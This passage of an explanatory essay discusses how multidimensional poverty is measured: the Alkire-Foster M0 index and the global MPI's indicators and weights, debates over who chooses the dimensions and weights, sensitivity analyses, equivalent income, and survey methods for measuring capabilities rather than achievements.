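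The choice between *H* and *M0* can also change how countries rank. *The global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI) 2025* (Alkire, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) reports that 47.2 per cent of people are poor in Tanzania and 45.1 per cent in Senegal. But poor people in Senegal have more deprivations on average, 50.2 per cent of the weighted total against 46.9 per cent in Tanzania, so Senegal has a slightly higher *M0*, 0.226 against 0.221. The two countries are close on both measures, so the reversal is weak evidence about which needs more help.

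### Breaking the total down

An analyst can split *M0* by any grouping of the population that the survey records, because a country's *M0* is the average of its groups' *M0* values, weighted by group size. Suppose Ines and Jomo live in a town and Kiran and Leila in a village. *M0* is 0.25 in the town and 0.5 in the village, so the average is 0.375. The village has half the people but two thirds of the measured poverty. *H* would not show this difference, because it is 0.5 in both places.

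*M0* also splits by indicator. For each indicator, the analyst finds the share of the whole population who are both poor and deprived in it, which Alkire and Foster call the censored headcount ratio. Writing *h*j(*k*) for this share,

*M0* = *w*1 *h*1(*k*) + *w*2 *h*2(*k*) + … + *w*d *h*d(*k*)

In the example, the shares are 0.5 each for income and sanitation and 0.25 each for schooling and nutrition. Half the population lacks schooling, but Leila's deprivation doesn't count because she isn't counted as poor. Income and sanitation each account for a third of *M0*, and schooling and nutrition for a sixth each. *H* can't be broken down this way, because a person is poor due to a combination of deprivations, not any single one.

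Alkire, Foster and colleagues compare two regions with almost the same *M0*, Ziguinchor in Senegal (0.319) and Barisal in Bangladesh (0.318), using surveys from 2005 and 2007. Child deaths contributed 22 per cent of *M0* in Ziguinchor and 13 per cent in Barisal, while undernutrition contributed 5 per cent and 22 per cent. In Ziguinchor 53 per cent of the population were poor and lacked safe water, compared with 2 per cent in Barisal. A government that knew only the *M0* values might have given both regions the same programme.

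The breakdown formula also shows that *M0* is sensitive to overlapping deprivations only because of the poverty cutoff, and that the choice of *k* determines how much overlap matters. If *k* is so low that any deprivation makes a person poor, no deprivations are censored, and *M0* is just a weighted average of the ordinary deprivation rates. Suppose that in each of two towns, half the people lack schooling and half lack clean water. In the first town, the same people lack both, while in the second, everybody lacks exactly one. With so low a *k* and equal weights, both towns score 0.5, which could be calculated from separate surveys of schooling and water. If *k* is 1, so that only people who lack both are poor, the first town still scores 0.5 but the second scores 0.

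### Yes-or-no data

Much of what surveys record about people's lives has no natural unit. A survey may sort toilets into four types from worst to best, and an analyst could number them 1, 2, 3 and 4 or, equally reasonably, 1, 2, 3 and 10. Changing the numbering changes the average and can reverse a comparison between two countries' averages, but the share of people below type 3 stays the same. *M0* uses only the ones and zeros, so the data only have to separate deprived from not deprived. Most other multidimensional poverty measures require more than that.

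Alkire and Foster connect this counting to Sen's concern with freedom. In 1990 the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu studied a measure of freedom that counts the options open to a person. If each indicator stands for a valuable functioning, *M0* counts the functionings that poor people lack, so Alkire and Foster describe it as a measure of "unfreedom". This interpretation assumes that people who lack a functioning also lack the opportunity for it. That is plausible for a household without safe water, but Sen's fasting person would count as deprived in nutrition despite being able to eat.

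### What M0 leaves out

Reducing everything to ones and zeros discards information about depth. If Jomo's income fell from 300 to 30, none of the three numbers would change, and a person with no schooling counts the same as one who stopped a year short of the cutoff. Alkire and Foster offer two further measures for data with a meaningful scale and a true zero. The analyst replaces each 1 with the size of the shortfall as a fraction of the cutoff, (*z*j − *x*ij) / *z*j. For Jomo's income this is (500 − 300) / 500 = 0.4, and it would be 0.94 if his income fell to 30. Averaging these gaps over all the deprivations of the poor, with the weights, gives *G*, and the adjusted poverty gap is

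*M1* = *H* × *A* × *G*

Squaring each gap before averaging gives *M2*, which puts more weight on the worst shortfalls. Neither *M1* nor *M2* is much use when a survey records only yes-or-no answers, such as whether a home has electricity, so *M0* is the one commonly used.

*M0* also doesn't depend on how evenly poor people share their deprivations. Alkire and colleagues compare the society above with one in which three of the four people have two deprivations each. There *H* is 0.75, *A* is 0.5, and *M0* is again 0.375, because one person deprived in every indicator and another deprived in half have as many deprivations in total as three people deprived in half. *M0* therefore doesn't reflect the view that Kiran's situation is especially urgent, though *A* is higher in the first society.

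### The global MPI

Users of the method choose the indicators, cutoffs and weights. Alkire and the economist Maria Emma Santos chose them for the global MPI in 2010, working with UNDP's Human Development Report Office, and a 2018 revision changed the definitions of five indicators. The MPI has the same three dimensions as the HDI, but it measures living standards by people's homes and belongings, while the HDI uses national income.

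| Dimension | Indicator | A household is deprived if | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Nutrition | any member under 70 with data is undernourished | 1/6 |
| Health | Child mortality | a child under 18 died in the five years before the survey | 1/6 |
| Education | Years of schooling | no eligible member has completed six years | 1/6 |
| Education | School attendance | a school-age child is not attending, up to the age for finishing class 8 | 1/6 |
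| Living standards | Cooking fuel | it cooks with dung, wood, charcoal, coal or another solid fuel | 1/18 |
| Living standards | Sanitation | it has no improved toilet, or shares one with other households | 1/18 |
| Living standards | Drinking water | it has no safe source, or the walk there and back takes 30 minutes or more | 1/18 |
| Living standards | Electricity | it has none | 1/18 |
| Living standards | Housing | the floor, roof or walls are of inadequate materials | 1/18 |
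| Living standards | Assets | it has no car or truck, and at most one item from a list including a radio, telephone, bicycle and refrigerator | 1/18 |

Each dimension has a third of the weight, divided equally among its indicators, so one health or education indicator counts as much as three living-standards indicators. Critics dispute these weights. A person is poor if their score is at least one third. They can reach that score with any two deprivations in health or education, one of those plus three in living standards, or all six in living standards. A family that has lost a child but has no other deprivation scores one sixth, so it isn't poor by this measure.

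OPHI also reports people with scores from 20 per cent up to the one-third cutoff as "vulnerable", and those with scores of 50 per cent or more as in severe poverty. It counts how many poor people are destitute to recover some of the information about depth. This count uses harsher deprivation cutoffs for most indicators, such as severe undernutrition or no toilet at all. OPHI also publishes the variance of poor people's scores to show inequality among the poor.

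Everyone in a household receives the same score. If one child is undernourished, the whole family counts as deprived in nutrition, and if one son has finished six years of school, his mother and sisters do not count as deprived in schooling, even if they cannot read. Alkire and colleagues say the available data required this, and they defend it by arguing that household members share some of the benefits and harms. As a result, the global MPI cannot show when a woman is worse off than the men she lives with. Sen had such women in mind, among others, when he criticised judging lives by satisfaction.

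### The 2026 figures

UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026) reports that 1.2 billion people live in multidimensional poverty, 18.9 per cent of the 6.3 billion people in the 108 countries it covers. Slightly more than half of them, 617 million, are children, and more than eight in ten live in rural areas. Sub-Saharan Africa has 616 million poor people, 51.4 per cent of its population.

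These headline figures are headcounts, so they would stay the same if every one of the 1.2 billion people became deprived in one more way. Tracking the severity of poverty therefore requires *M0* too. UNDP uses *M0* to judge progress over time, and by that measure 33 of the 89 countries with suitable data have halved their poverty in under 15 years.

The number of people in multidimensional poverty has risen for the first time since the index began. UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026) gives the increase as 51.5 million people on a like-for-like basis. Population growth accounts for part of this increase.

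For comparison, *Beyond a single metric* (Alkire, Nogales and Ouagague, 2026) reports that 971 million people in the 108 countries live on less than $3 a day, the World Bank's line for extreme poverty. We can't tell from the two totals how many people are poor by both standards. That would take surveys that measure income and the ten indicators for the same households.

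## Who should choose the dimensions and weights, and should they be combined at all?

Different designers would probably have chosen different indicators and weights for the global MPI. Philosophers and economists disagree about who has the authority to make such choices. Some also oppose combining the results into a single number.

### Nussbaum's list and Sen's objection

Nussbaum's answer is her own list of ten central capabilities, which she sets out in *Creating Capabilities*.

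| Capability | What a person should be able to do |
|---|---|
| Life | Live to the end of a life of normal length |
| Bodily health | Be healthy, well nourished and adequately housed |
| Bodily integrity | Move about freely, be safe from assault, and make choices about sex and reproduction |
| Senses, imagination and thought | Think and create with the help of an adequate education, and speak and worship freely |
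| Emotions | Love, grieve and be angry without fear blighting these feelings |
| Practical reason | Form a view of what is good and plan a life around it |
| Affiliation | Live with and for others, with self-respect and without humiliation |
| Other species | Live with concern for animals, plants and nature |
| Play | Laugh, play and enjoy recreation |
| Control over one's environment | Take part in politics, own property and seek work on equal terms with others |

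Nussbaum intends her list of ten capabilities as a basis for constitutions, and a court can enforce a right to schooling more easily than a general right to freedom. Everyone must reach a threshold for each capability, so a government can't make up for censorship by improving hospitals. The list therefore needs no weights to judge whether everyone is above every threshold. Weights are needed to compare how far two countries fall short.

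Nussbaum's list is less rigid than critics sometimes suggest. She has revised it, and she leaves the details to each country's citizens, legislature and courts. German law, for example, forbids some antisemitic speech that American law protects, and she thinks each rule may suit its country's history.

*Normative Choices in Measurement Design*, a chapter of the 2015 book by Alkire, Foster and colleagues, quotes Sen's objection to "a grand mausoleum to one fixed and final list of capabilities". Sen doesn't object to lists as such, but he thinks a list should depend on its purpose, so a measure of child poverty needs different items from a measure of national development. Lists also go out of date. When India became independent in 1947, it made sense to concentrate on elementary schooling and basic health, but the internet has since made access to long-distance communication important too.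 Sen also thinks that people learn from arguing about what matters and sometimes change their minds, and that they have less reason to argue if a philosopher has already settled the answer.

Nussbaum can accept much of this, because her list has a single purpose and she is willing to revise it. They still disagree about what to do when public discussion goes badly. If men dominate a village meeting, it may leave out women's safety, but the women can appeal to a list that already includes bodily integrity. *Normative Choices in Measurement Design* concedes that participation is a poor way to choose dimensions where conflict, inequality or misinformation distorts it. But the authority of a philosopher's list is also open to question, because nobody elected the philosopher to write it.

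### A procedure in place of a list

The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns proposed a middle course in 2003. She set out five criteria that anyone drawing up a list should meet:

- State the list explicitly, so that others can discuss and defend it.
- Explain the method that produced it.
- Pitch it at a level that suits the context, whether philosophical, political or statistical.
- For practical uses, draw up an ideal list first and only then cut it down to what the data and politics allow.
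- Include everything important, with no item that reduces to another.

Robeyns applied the procedure to inequality between women and men in Western countries. She began by brainstorming, then checked her draft against academic work, activists' writings and other lists, and discussed it with other people. Her final list had fourteen items, including unpaid care work, mobility and control over one's own time. The fourth criterion is especially useful for reading official statistics, because the gap between the two lists shows what statisticians left out for lack of data. The procedure doesn't guarantee that two researchers will produce the same list, and Robeyns didn't intend it to.

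### Lists from a law and from focus groups

Mexico took the dimensions of its official poverty measure from its constitution and a 2004 law on social development. The government had formed a committee in 2001 to propose the measure. According to *Normative Choices in Measurement Design*, the committee adopted six criteria from Foster and two other foreign experts, including that the measure should be easy to describe, fit common-sense ideas of poverty and work with the available data.

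The law then named the subjects the measure had to cover. Mexico's official method, published in 2009, counts a person as poor if their income is below a set line and they also lack at least one of six social rights: education, health care, social security, decent housing, basic services at home, and food. The designers weighted the rights equally and required only one to be missing because they reasoned that no right is less binding than another. The law also listed social cohesion, which the government reports for places instead of individuals. The legal basis didn't remove the need for judgement. For example, someone who lacks five of the rights but has an income above the line counts as "vulnerable" and not as poor.

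El Salvador began with focus groups in poor communities, where people described what poverty meant in their own lives. The official measure that followed in 2015 has 20 equally weighted indicators. They include crime, unstable work and a lack of public space for recreation, none of which is in the global MPI.

In India, by contrast, the government's policy institute, NITI Aayog, adapted the global MPI by adding indicators for bank accounts and maternal health. Krishnan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) object in *Assumptions Matter* that the choice of indicators, weights and cutoff still rests on subjective judgement. This is also true in Mexico and El Salvador, but critics there can at least trace many of the judgements to a law or a consultation.

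### How weights decide who is better off

Leaving a dimension off the list gives it a weight of zero, so the choice of a list is already a choice about weights. To show what the remaining weights do, the economists Decancq and Lugo (2008), in *Setting Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-being and Deprivation*, compare two imaginary people. Ann has an income of $1,000 and a life expectancy of 90, while Bob has $2,000 and a life expectancy of 50. Their index divides each figure by the median for the society and takes a weighted average:

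index = *w*y × (income / median income) + *w*h × (life expectancy / median life expectancy)

where *w*y is the weight on income and *w*h the weight on health. An extra year of life adds *w*h / median life expectancy to the index, and an extra dollar adds *w*y / median income. Dividing the first by the second gives the value of a year in dollars:

(*w*h / *w*y) × (median income / median life expectancy)

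Ann has 40 more years than Bob but $1,000 less, so she is better off only if 40 years are worth more than $1,000.

| Case | Weights (income, health) | Medians | Value of a year | Value of 40 years | Better off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1/2, 1/2 | $2,500 and 80 years | $31.25 | $1,250 | Ann |
| More weight on income | 3/4, 1/4 | $2,500 and 80 years | $10.42 | $417 | Bob |
| Other people become poorer and less healthy | 1/2, 1/2 | $1,000 and 60 years | $16.67 | $667 | Bob |

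In the last case, Bob overtakes Ann because the medians have fallen. The weights are still equal, and neither person's life has changed. The trade-off that equal weights imply therefore depends on how each dimension is scaled, as the HDI's monetary value for a year of life also showed.

### Three families of weights

Decancq and Lugo (2010), in *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being*, sort the methods for setting weights into three families.

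Normative weights come from someone's judgement about what matters. Equal weights are the most common kind, but some researchers ask experts. Shyamal Chowdhury and Lyn Squire surveyed development researchers around the world, who scored each component of the HDI from zero to ten. The average weights did not differ statistically significantly from the equal weights UNDP used. This is mildly reassuring about the HDI, but development researchers may not share the values of the people whose lives they rate, a problem Decancq and Lugo call paternalism.

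Data-driven weights come from the pattern of achievements or deprivations in a population, with no explicit judgement about their importance. In 1988, Meghnad Desai and Anup Shah weighted each deprivation by the share of people who did not suffer it, because lacking something that nearly everybody has may feel worse than lacking a luxury. Decancq and Lugo raise the philosopher David Hume's objection that no statement about what ought to be follows from facts alone, so how common a deprivation is does not determine how bad it is.

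Hybrid methods combine data with people's own valuations. In the Maldives, Hans de Kruijk and Martine Rutten used a household survey that asked a random sample of people to rank dimensions by their importance for the standard of living. They turned each person's ranking into weights and averaged them. This answers the complaint about experts, but people whose rankings are far from the average still have their lives judged by other people's priorities.

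### Weights that move with the data

Data-driven weights have a further problem, which a small example makes plain. Suppose that eight people out of ten are undernourished and one lacks schooling. Under Desai and Shah's rule, the weights are proportional to 0.2 for nutrition and 0.9 for schooling, or 0.18 and 0.82 once they add up to 1. If any deprivation makes a person poor, the society's poverty score is

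0.8 × 0.18 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.23

Now a ninth person becomes undernourished and nothing else changes. The weights become 0.1 and 0.9, and the score is

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

Measured poverty has fallen because another person went hungry. Undernourishment is now more common, so it gets less weight, which lowers the scores of the eight people who were already undernourished even though they are no better fed.

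In *Endogenous Weights and Multidimensional Poverty*, Dutta, Nogales and Yalonetzky (2021) proved that broad classes of data-driven weights allow such results. They also tested two kinds of these weights on the ten MPI indicators, using surveys of 108,093 people in Ecuador and 17,465 in Uganda. One kind gave more weight to rarer deprivations, and the other came from principal component analysis, a statistical technique that gives most weight to indicators that vary together. The researchers relabelled a growing share of the well-nourished people as undernourished, in steps of 5 percentage points.

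With fixed weights, measured poverty rose throughout. With the frequency weights, Ecuador's score peaked at the 35 per cent step and Uganda's at the 50 per cent step, and both stayed lower at every later step. Weights from principal component analysis also produced falls in both countries. When Dutta and colleagues added deprivations only on Ecuador's coast, measured poverty there sometimes rose while measured national poverty fell.

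A researcher can prevent this by calculating the weights once and keeping them fixed, as Louis-Marie Asselin and Vu Tuan Anh did in Vietnam. Fixed weights make comparisons over time consistent, but that doesn't justify using correlations in one year's survey to decide how much health matters. In Ecuador, principal component analysis gave health little weight because poor health was only weakly related to the other deprivations. That weak relationship could equally be a reason to measure health separately.

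These methods are appealing because no official or professor has to pick the weights. *Optimizing Data-driven Weights In Multidimensional Indexes* (2025) still describes weights as arbitrary, particularly when they come from the opinions of researchers or survey respondents. But people can at least argue with a published opinion, and weights based on it don't change when someone goes hungry.

### One number or several?

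Ravallion would rather avoid most of these choices. He agrees that income isn't all that matters to poor people, but in *On multidimensional indices of poverty* (2011) he recommends a credible set of indices suited to each setting, often called a dashboard, instead of a single multidimensional index.

A combined index forces comparisons that few people would defend. Under the global MPI's weights, the death of a child counts as much as having no electricity, cooking with wood and living on a dirt floor. Ravallion argues that an analyst shouldn't set such weights alone. Where weights are unavoidable, he wants them to be consistent, as far as possible, with the choices that well-informed poor people make. He also prefers to combine what people have attained, using prices where appropriate, instead of combining deprivations. A dashboard, which reports each dimension separately, also suits the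 way governments work, because a health ministry needs to know about illness and can do little with a number that combines it with housing conditions.

Alkire and Foster reply that a dashboard of separate averages doesn't show which people are deprived in several ways at once. Publishing the number of people with each combination of deprivations would show the overlap, but ten yes-or-no indicators have 1,024 possible combinations. To say who is poor, somebody must choose a rule for which combinations are bad enough. Even counting deprivations is such a rule, and it gives each one equal weight. Decancq and Lugo accept item-by-item reporting for a planner who wants to know how policy is doing in each area, but not for one who wants to know how citizens are doing.

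*Normative Choices in Measurement Design* adds that weights are easier to defend in the Alkire-Foster method than in the HDI. The HDI's weights have to give a sensible value to every extra year of life and every extra dollar, from any starting point. In the MPI, which uses the Alkire-Foster method, the weights only compare the presence of one deprivation with the presence of another. That is a simpler task, but it still requires someone to decide how much a child's death should count relative to a dirt floor.

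Using market prices as weights does not fully avoid the need for judgment. Alkire and colleagues cite Sen's objection that markets set prices for commodities, not for functionings such as being well nourished. Where a market is missing or harms third parties, an analyst also has to decide whether and how to adjust the price.

The two sides are closer in practice than in theory, because OPHI publishes the MPI together with the figures for each indicator. A reader can use those figures as a dashboard and ignore the total. Ravallion's objection is strongest when a government or donor allocates money using only the total, and Alkire and Foster's applies when they look only at the separate averages.

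### How much do the MPI's weights matter?

Alkire and Foster also argue that anyone can test published weights. If every reasonable set of weights gives the same answer, people can agree on the answer without agreeing on the weights. But sometimes the answer changes with the weights. Decancq and Lugo describe a 1987 study of 329 American metropolitan areas, in which Richard Becker and colleagues varied the weights on such things as climate, health and safety. Depending on the weights, 134 areas could come first and 150 could come last, including 59 that could do either.

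Poverty rankings are more likely to hold when the weights change, because deprivations tend to occur together, and the more closely the dimensions move together, the less the weights matter. Countries with very different poverty rates can be especially easy to rank. In the 2019 global MPI, 0.8 per cent of people were poor in Thailand and 90.5 per cent in Niger, and no reasonable weights would reverse that order. The order is less certain when the rates are closer. *First Order Dominance Techniques and Multidimensional Poverty Indices* (Permanyer and Hussain, 2017) uses 48 national surveys to show how a stricter test, which doesn't depend on a particular set of weights, can separate the country comparisons that hold under other specifications from those that don't.

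Regions of the same country are often more alike than countries are, so changing the weights is more likely to change their ranking. Alkire and Nogales Carvajal (2019), in *Sensitivity Analyses in Poverty Measurement*, recalculated the share of people who are poor in 1,226 regions of 98 countries. They varied the weight of each of the three dimensions from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 5 points, which makes 231 combinations. They called 21 of these plausible because every dimension had between 25 and 50 per cent of the weight. For each country, they compared every pair of regions and counted how often the result was the same as under the official weights.

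Across the plausible weights, usually at least 95 per cent of comparisons between regions stayed the same in Algeria, India, Mozambique and Senegal, and at least 85 per cent in Bangladesh, Ghana and Niger. In Thailand the figure fell to around 65 per cent for some weights. Thailand has only five regions in the survey, which make ten pairs, and hardly anyone there is poor by this measure. India has 36 regions and 630 pairs, so about 30 comparisons could change even if 95 per cent stayed the same.

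Regions can keep their ranks while the people who count as poor change. To measure this change, Alkire and Nogales Carvajal took two sets of weights and divided the number of people who are poor under both by the number who are poor under at least one. Suppose each set classes 20 people in 100 as poor and 15 of them are the same people. The overlap is 15 / 25, or 0.6. For most countries the overlap was at least 0.65 under plausible weights, and often above 0.85. But in about a tenth of the cases, spread over 46 countries, it was 0.55 or less. In India, raising the weight on living standards to 45 per cent lowered the overlap to 0.70, mainly by adding people with poor housing and few belongings who had previously been just above the line.

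Dropping a single living-standards indicator often lowered the overlap to between 0.6 and 0.8, about as much as a large change in the weights would. The argument over weights may therefore have distracted from the choice of indicators.

These results support using the MPI to compare regions more than they support using it to decide which households receive a cash transfer. They come from an early draft by researchers who work on the MPI and who used their own judgement to decide what range of weights was plausible. The results are less reassuring for someone who thinks health deserves 70 per cent of the weight. The Life Course Centre, an Australian research centre, also reports a finding by José Gallegos, Gaston Yalonetzky and Francisco Azpitarte that comparisons based on counting deprivations, the general method behind the MPI, can be highly sensitive to weights and cutoffs.

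### Weights from people's own preferences

Ravallion wants weights that match poor people's informed choices. The French economist Marc Fleurbaey and several colleagues go further and propose valuing each person's life by that person's own considered trade-offs. Their measure, called equivalent income, is the income at which the person, with everything else at a reference level such as good health, would consider themselves exactly as well off as they actually are.

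Suppose two people each earn $20,000 a year and have the same chronic illness. One would give up $8,000 of that income to be healthy, and the other would give up $2,000. Subtracting these amounts gives equivalent incomes of $12,000 and $18,000, so the first person is worse off. An index with common weights would rate them the same. Equivalent income lets the weights differ between people, which avoids imposing an expert's or an average citizen's priorities on anyone.

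The method relies on preferences, but it doesn't measure satisfaction. Suppose that a survey of life satisfaction fits the equation

satisfaction = *a* × ln(income) + *b* × health + *e*

where health is 1 for a healthy person and 0 for a sick one, and *e* is everything else that affects a person's answer, including temperament. To find a sick person's equivalent income *y*\*, set health to 1 and look for the income that leaves satisfaction unchanged:

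*a* × ln *y*\* + *b* + *e* = *a* × ln *y* + *e*

The *e* cancels, which leaves

*y*\* = *y* × exp(−*b*/*a*)

If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.25, a sick person's income of $20,000 is equivalent to about $12,100 in good health. A cheerful sick person and a gloomy one get the same result if they would make the same trade-offs. This answers part of Sen's case against utility, because his contented disabled person would count as worse off if they would give something up to be able to move about.

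Decancq and Lugo report that Fleurbaey and Guillaume Gaulier used this idea to compare living standards between countries, adjusting incomes for the risk of unemployment, healthy life expectancy and the make-up of households. The European Commission Joint Research Centre's *Composite indices and preference-based measures of wellbeing* notes that preference-based measures need a great deal of data, but also that the trade-offs in ordinary composite indices are often hard to see.

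Equivalent income still requires a value judgement, because somebody must choose the reference level. If the reference were the two people's present illness instead of good health, both would have the same equivalent income, $20,000. Fleurbaey favours good health as the reference because it lets us compare two healthy people by their incomes alone.

Capability theorists also worry that hardship can change both how satisfied people feel and how much they would give up for things like health or schooling. In the equation, a person who has adapted to illness may have a smaller *b* as well as a larger *e*. A woman who has learned to think of schooling as something for her brothers might give up very little income for it, so her equivalent income would be nearly as high as her actual income. The philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner De-Shalit, whom *Normative Choices in Measurement Design* discusses,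 accept that weights must draw on people's own views to be legitimate in a democracy. They also want other evidence, because people's valuations can reflect distorted beliefs or inexperience with the alternatives.

Fleurbaey responds that the measure should use considered preferences, which people hold after they have understood and thought about the options. That brings him close to Sen, who expects public discussion to change people's valuations and accepts a range of weights where people don't fully agree. Fleurbaey and Nussbaum disagree most about someone who has had the information and the discussion and still cares little for schooling. On Fleurbaey's measure, her lack of schooling is a small loss, but Nussbaum would say that the government still owes her the opportunity, whether or not she takes it up.

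## Do the indicators show what people can do, or only what they have done?

A nutrition survey will record both Sen's fasting person and his starving person as undernourished, though only the fasting person could eat. The capability approach treats that as a large difference, but no choice of weights would make the HDI or the global MPI show it, because none of their indicators measures people's options. They measure achievements, such as length of life, nutrition and schooling, or resources, such as income, electricity and a refrigerator.

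Statisticians have a practical reason to measure what people have done. Achievements are nearly always easier to observe than opportunities, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Sometimes achievements are also the right thing to measure. Infants and people with advanced dementia cannot choose whether to be well nourished, so what matters is whether they are. Achievements also reveal conflicts between people's opportunities. Two parents may each be able to take a demanding job, but only one can do so if their child needs constant care.

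Sen suggested a compromise he called a "refined functioning", which describes what a person does together with the alternatives they had. Fasting, defined as "choosing to starve when one does have other options", is then a different functioning from starving. This solves the conceptual problem, but whoever measures refined functionings still has to find out what the alternatives were.

### The defence from basic needs

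Defenders of the existing indicators can argue that the distinction hardly matters for basic needs. Few people who could eat properly choose to be undernourished, so a low achievement almost always shows a missing capability. Alkire (2011), in *Multidimensional Poverty and its Discontents*, accepts exceptions, such as people whose low body mass comes from "fasting or fashion". She relies on the poverty cutoff to exclude them, since someone who fasts but lacks nothing else has too few deprivations to count as poor.

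*Revising the Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (Alkire, Kanagaratnam and colleagues, 2020) includes figures from 105 countries that allow a rough test of whether people are deprived by choice. For each indicator, it gives the share of people deprived in that indicator who have no other deprivation. If many people were deprived by choice, many should be deprived in only one thing. The share is highest for nutrition, at 18.6 per cent, and lowest for electricity, at 0.6 per cent. Nearly two thirds of the people deprived in nutrition have at least two other deprivations, and it is hard to believe that many of them are choosing to eat too little. The test is indirect, because a person with several deprivations may still have chosen one of them, but it supports the defence of the indicators as evidence of what people can do where poverty is widespread.

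The defence is weaker in rich countries. The HDI counts up to 18 years of expected schooling, so a young person who leaves education early for a job she wants lowers the average as much as one who leaves because she can't afford to stay.

Even if lacking something basic shows that a person could not have it, having it doesn't show that the person is free. A prisoner may be well fed. A woman whose husband controls all the money and forbids her to go out may live in a household that isn't deprived on any of the MPI's ten indicators.

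Some indicators wrongly count people as deprived for reasons unrelated to choice. Alkire mentions people who cook with wood in a separate, ventilated kitchen, and places where an earth floor is no hardship. These people have what the indicator is supposed to represent, but in another way. She again relies on the cutoff, which excludes such cases only if the household has few other deprivations.

### Six years in a classroom

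Both indices measure education by years of schooling, but a child can attend school for six years and learn very little. Alkire and Jahan (2018), in *The New Global MPI 2018*, concede that years of schooling are an "exceedingly poor proxy for learning". Both were responsible for the index, Jahan as director of UNDP's Human Development Report Office.

The revision of the MPI raised the schooling cutoff from five completed years to six, because more countries have six years of primary school than five. The new standard is stricter, but it doesn't answer the objection. A household passes if one member completed six years of school, even if the teaching was bad. If no member did, the household fails, even if one of them taught herself to read well.

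Alkire and Jahan kept the indicator because the surveys did not contain enough data on what people had learned. They wanted every indicator to be available for at least 75 countries and 3.5 billion people. They hope to measure learning instead when the data allow it. That would be an improvement, because for skills the gap between achievement and capability is small. Someone who passes a reading test has shown that she can read, whether or not she chooses to read in her daily life.

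The current rule already assumes that schooling produces such a skill. It counts household members aged ten and over, on the grounds that an educated child of that age can probably read for the rest of the family. That is a good reason to count children who can read, but the survey only records that they went to school.

### A child's death

A child who dies loses every capability, but a household survey counts only living people. The MPI therefore classifies the surviving household members as deprived in health, using the death as a sign of the conditions they live in.

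The original index counted any child's death, however long ago. A couple who had lost a baby fifteen years earlier and now lived next to a good clinic scored the same on this indicator as a couple who had lost one the month before, and no government action could change that score. The designers knew of this weakness, but in 2010 few surveys from one of their main sources recorded when a child had died.

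The people who revised the child mortality indicator asked whether a family that lost a child ten years ago is less affected, emotionally and financially, than one that lost a child recently. MPPN, a network of governments and organisations that work on multidimensional poverty, reports that they chose to focus on recent deaths for policy relevance, because governments have more incentive to act on them. Since 2018 the index has counted only deaths in the five years before the survey, and since 2019 only those of children under 18. Policy relevance is a good reason to prefer recent deaths, but it doesn't establish whether families are less affected by a death that happened longer ago.

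The new rule could not be applied in 14 countries whose surveys did not give the date of death. The 2018 index still counted every death there, which made those countries harder to compare with the rest. An experimental version of the index had counted undated deaths only if the mother was under 35, on the assumption that older women's losses were mostly long past. Indian data from 2015–16 undermined that assumption, because women of 35 and over reported 28 per cent of the child deaths in the previous five years. The indicator also misses children whose mothers have died, moved away or did not take part in the survey, so Alkire and Jahan describe the indicator as a lower bound.

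A household is now no longer marked as deprived on this indicator five years after a child's death, even if its water, food and medical care are as bad as before. If its score was exactly one third, it also stops being counted as poor. Chance matters too, since one of two equally unhealthy households may lose a child while the other does not. The indicator is therefore better at showing health conditions across a region, where luck averages out, than in a particular home.

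### Asking for the reason

Surveys could ask people directly about their options. Anand, Santos and Smith (2008), in *The measurement of capabilities*, found that some already did, for instance by asking whether a person has the use of a car when they need one, or what prevents them from moving house. Another method is to ask people what they do and why. A third is to ask only about things that practically nobody would choose, such as being assaulted. This is a version of the defence from basic needs.

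The economist Paul Anand and several other economists and philosophers used all these methods in a British survey based on Nussbaum's list (Anand, Hunter and colleagues, 2009, *The Development of Capability Indicators*). The polling company YouGov put the questions to 1,048 members of its online panel in February 2005. The survey took about 20 minutes and produced more than 60 indicators.

The researchers asked people whether they eat fresh meat, chicken or fish at least twice a week and, if not, why not. They counted people as lacking the capability only if they said they could not afford to. Vegetarians and people who dislike meat counted as having the capability but not using it. This is almost exactly the distinction between fasting and starving. Similar questions covered taking a week's holiday and meeting friends or family for a drink or a meal.

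The coding is open to dispute because the researchers treated lack of time like lack of interest. Someone who works two jobs and never has a free evening therefore counts as able to see friends. Sen insisted on looking at combinations of functionings, which suggests that this person should count as unable, since they can earn enough or see friends but can't do both.

Other questions did not separate capability from achievement. Respondents said whether they had recently lost sleep over worry or thought of themselves as worthless. These answers describe a state of mind and are only indirect evidence of what a person is able to do.

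The answers about violence show why the distinction matters. Men were more likely to have suffered a violent assault that was neither sexual nor domestic (34 per cent against 12). Women were more likely to have suffered sexual assault (15 per cent against 5) and domestic violence (23 against 10), and they were much more afraid to walk near home after dark. The first pair of figures alone would suggest that women move about more freely than men. Anand, Santos and Smith add that such a capability is a matter of degree, because most people can go out at night if they accept the risk.

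They also sorted the respondents into groups with similar answers. The best-fitting model had six groups, and one of them, with about 8 per cent of the sample, scored at or near the bottom on nearly everything. Its members had the lowest average income, about 60 per cent were women, and just over half said their health limited what they did.

Anand, Hunter and colleagues then tested which indicators were associated with satisfaction with life as a whole. Seventeen were, including adequate housing, playing a useful role, having a plan for one's life, and not having suffered racial discrimination at work. Together with two questions about work status, they accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in satisfaction. Household income was also related to satisfaction, but most of the other associations remained after the researchers controlled for it.

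There are three reasons to be cautious about the list. The researchers began with more than 60 indicators and dropped the weakest until only statistically significant ones were left, which tends to keep some that are significant only by chance. They also point out that several questions came from research on mental health, so a link with satisfaction is to be expected. Finally, Sen argued that people can be satisfied even when their capabilities are poor, so an indicator that doesn't predict satisfaction may still measure something important.

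### Five questions for health economics

Health economists needed a much shorter measure. They usually compare treatments by the number of quality-adjusted life years each produces, counting a year of full health as 1 and a year of poor health as less. This method can undervalue a wheelchair, which may make a person far more independent without improving their health.

Hareth Al-Janabi and colleagues developed a questionnaire called ICECAP-A to capture such benefits. According to *A longitudinal assessment of the responsiveness of the ICECAP-A*, they interviewed 36 people about what mattered in their lives, identified five attributes, and held 18 more interviews to get the wording right. The questionnaire has one question for each attribute, with four possible answers ranging from no capability to full capability. *Proxy responses to ICECAP-A* explains that the answers use phrases such as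 "I am able to" and "I can have" to direct people to what they could do rather than what they are doing.

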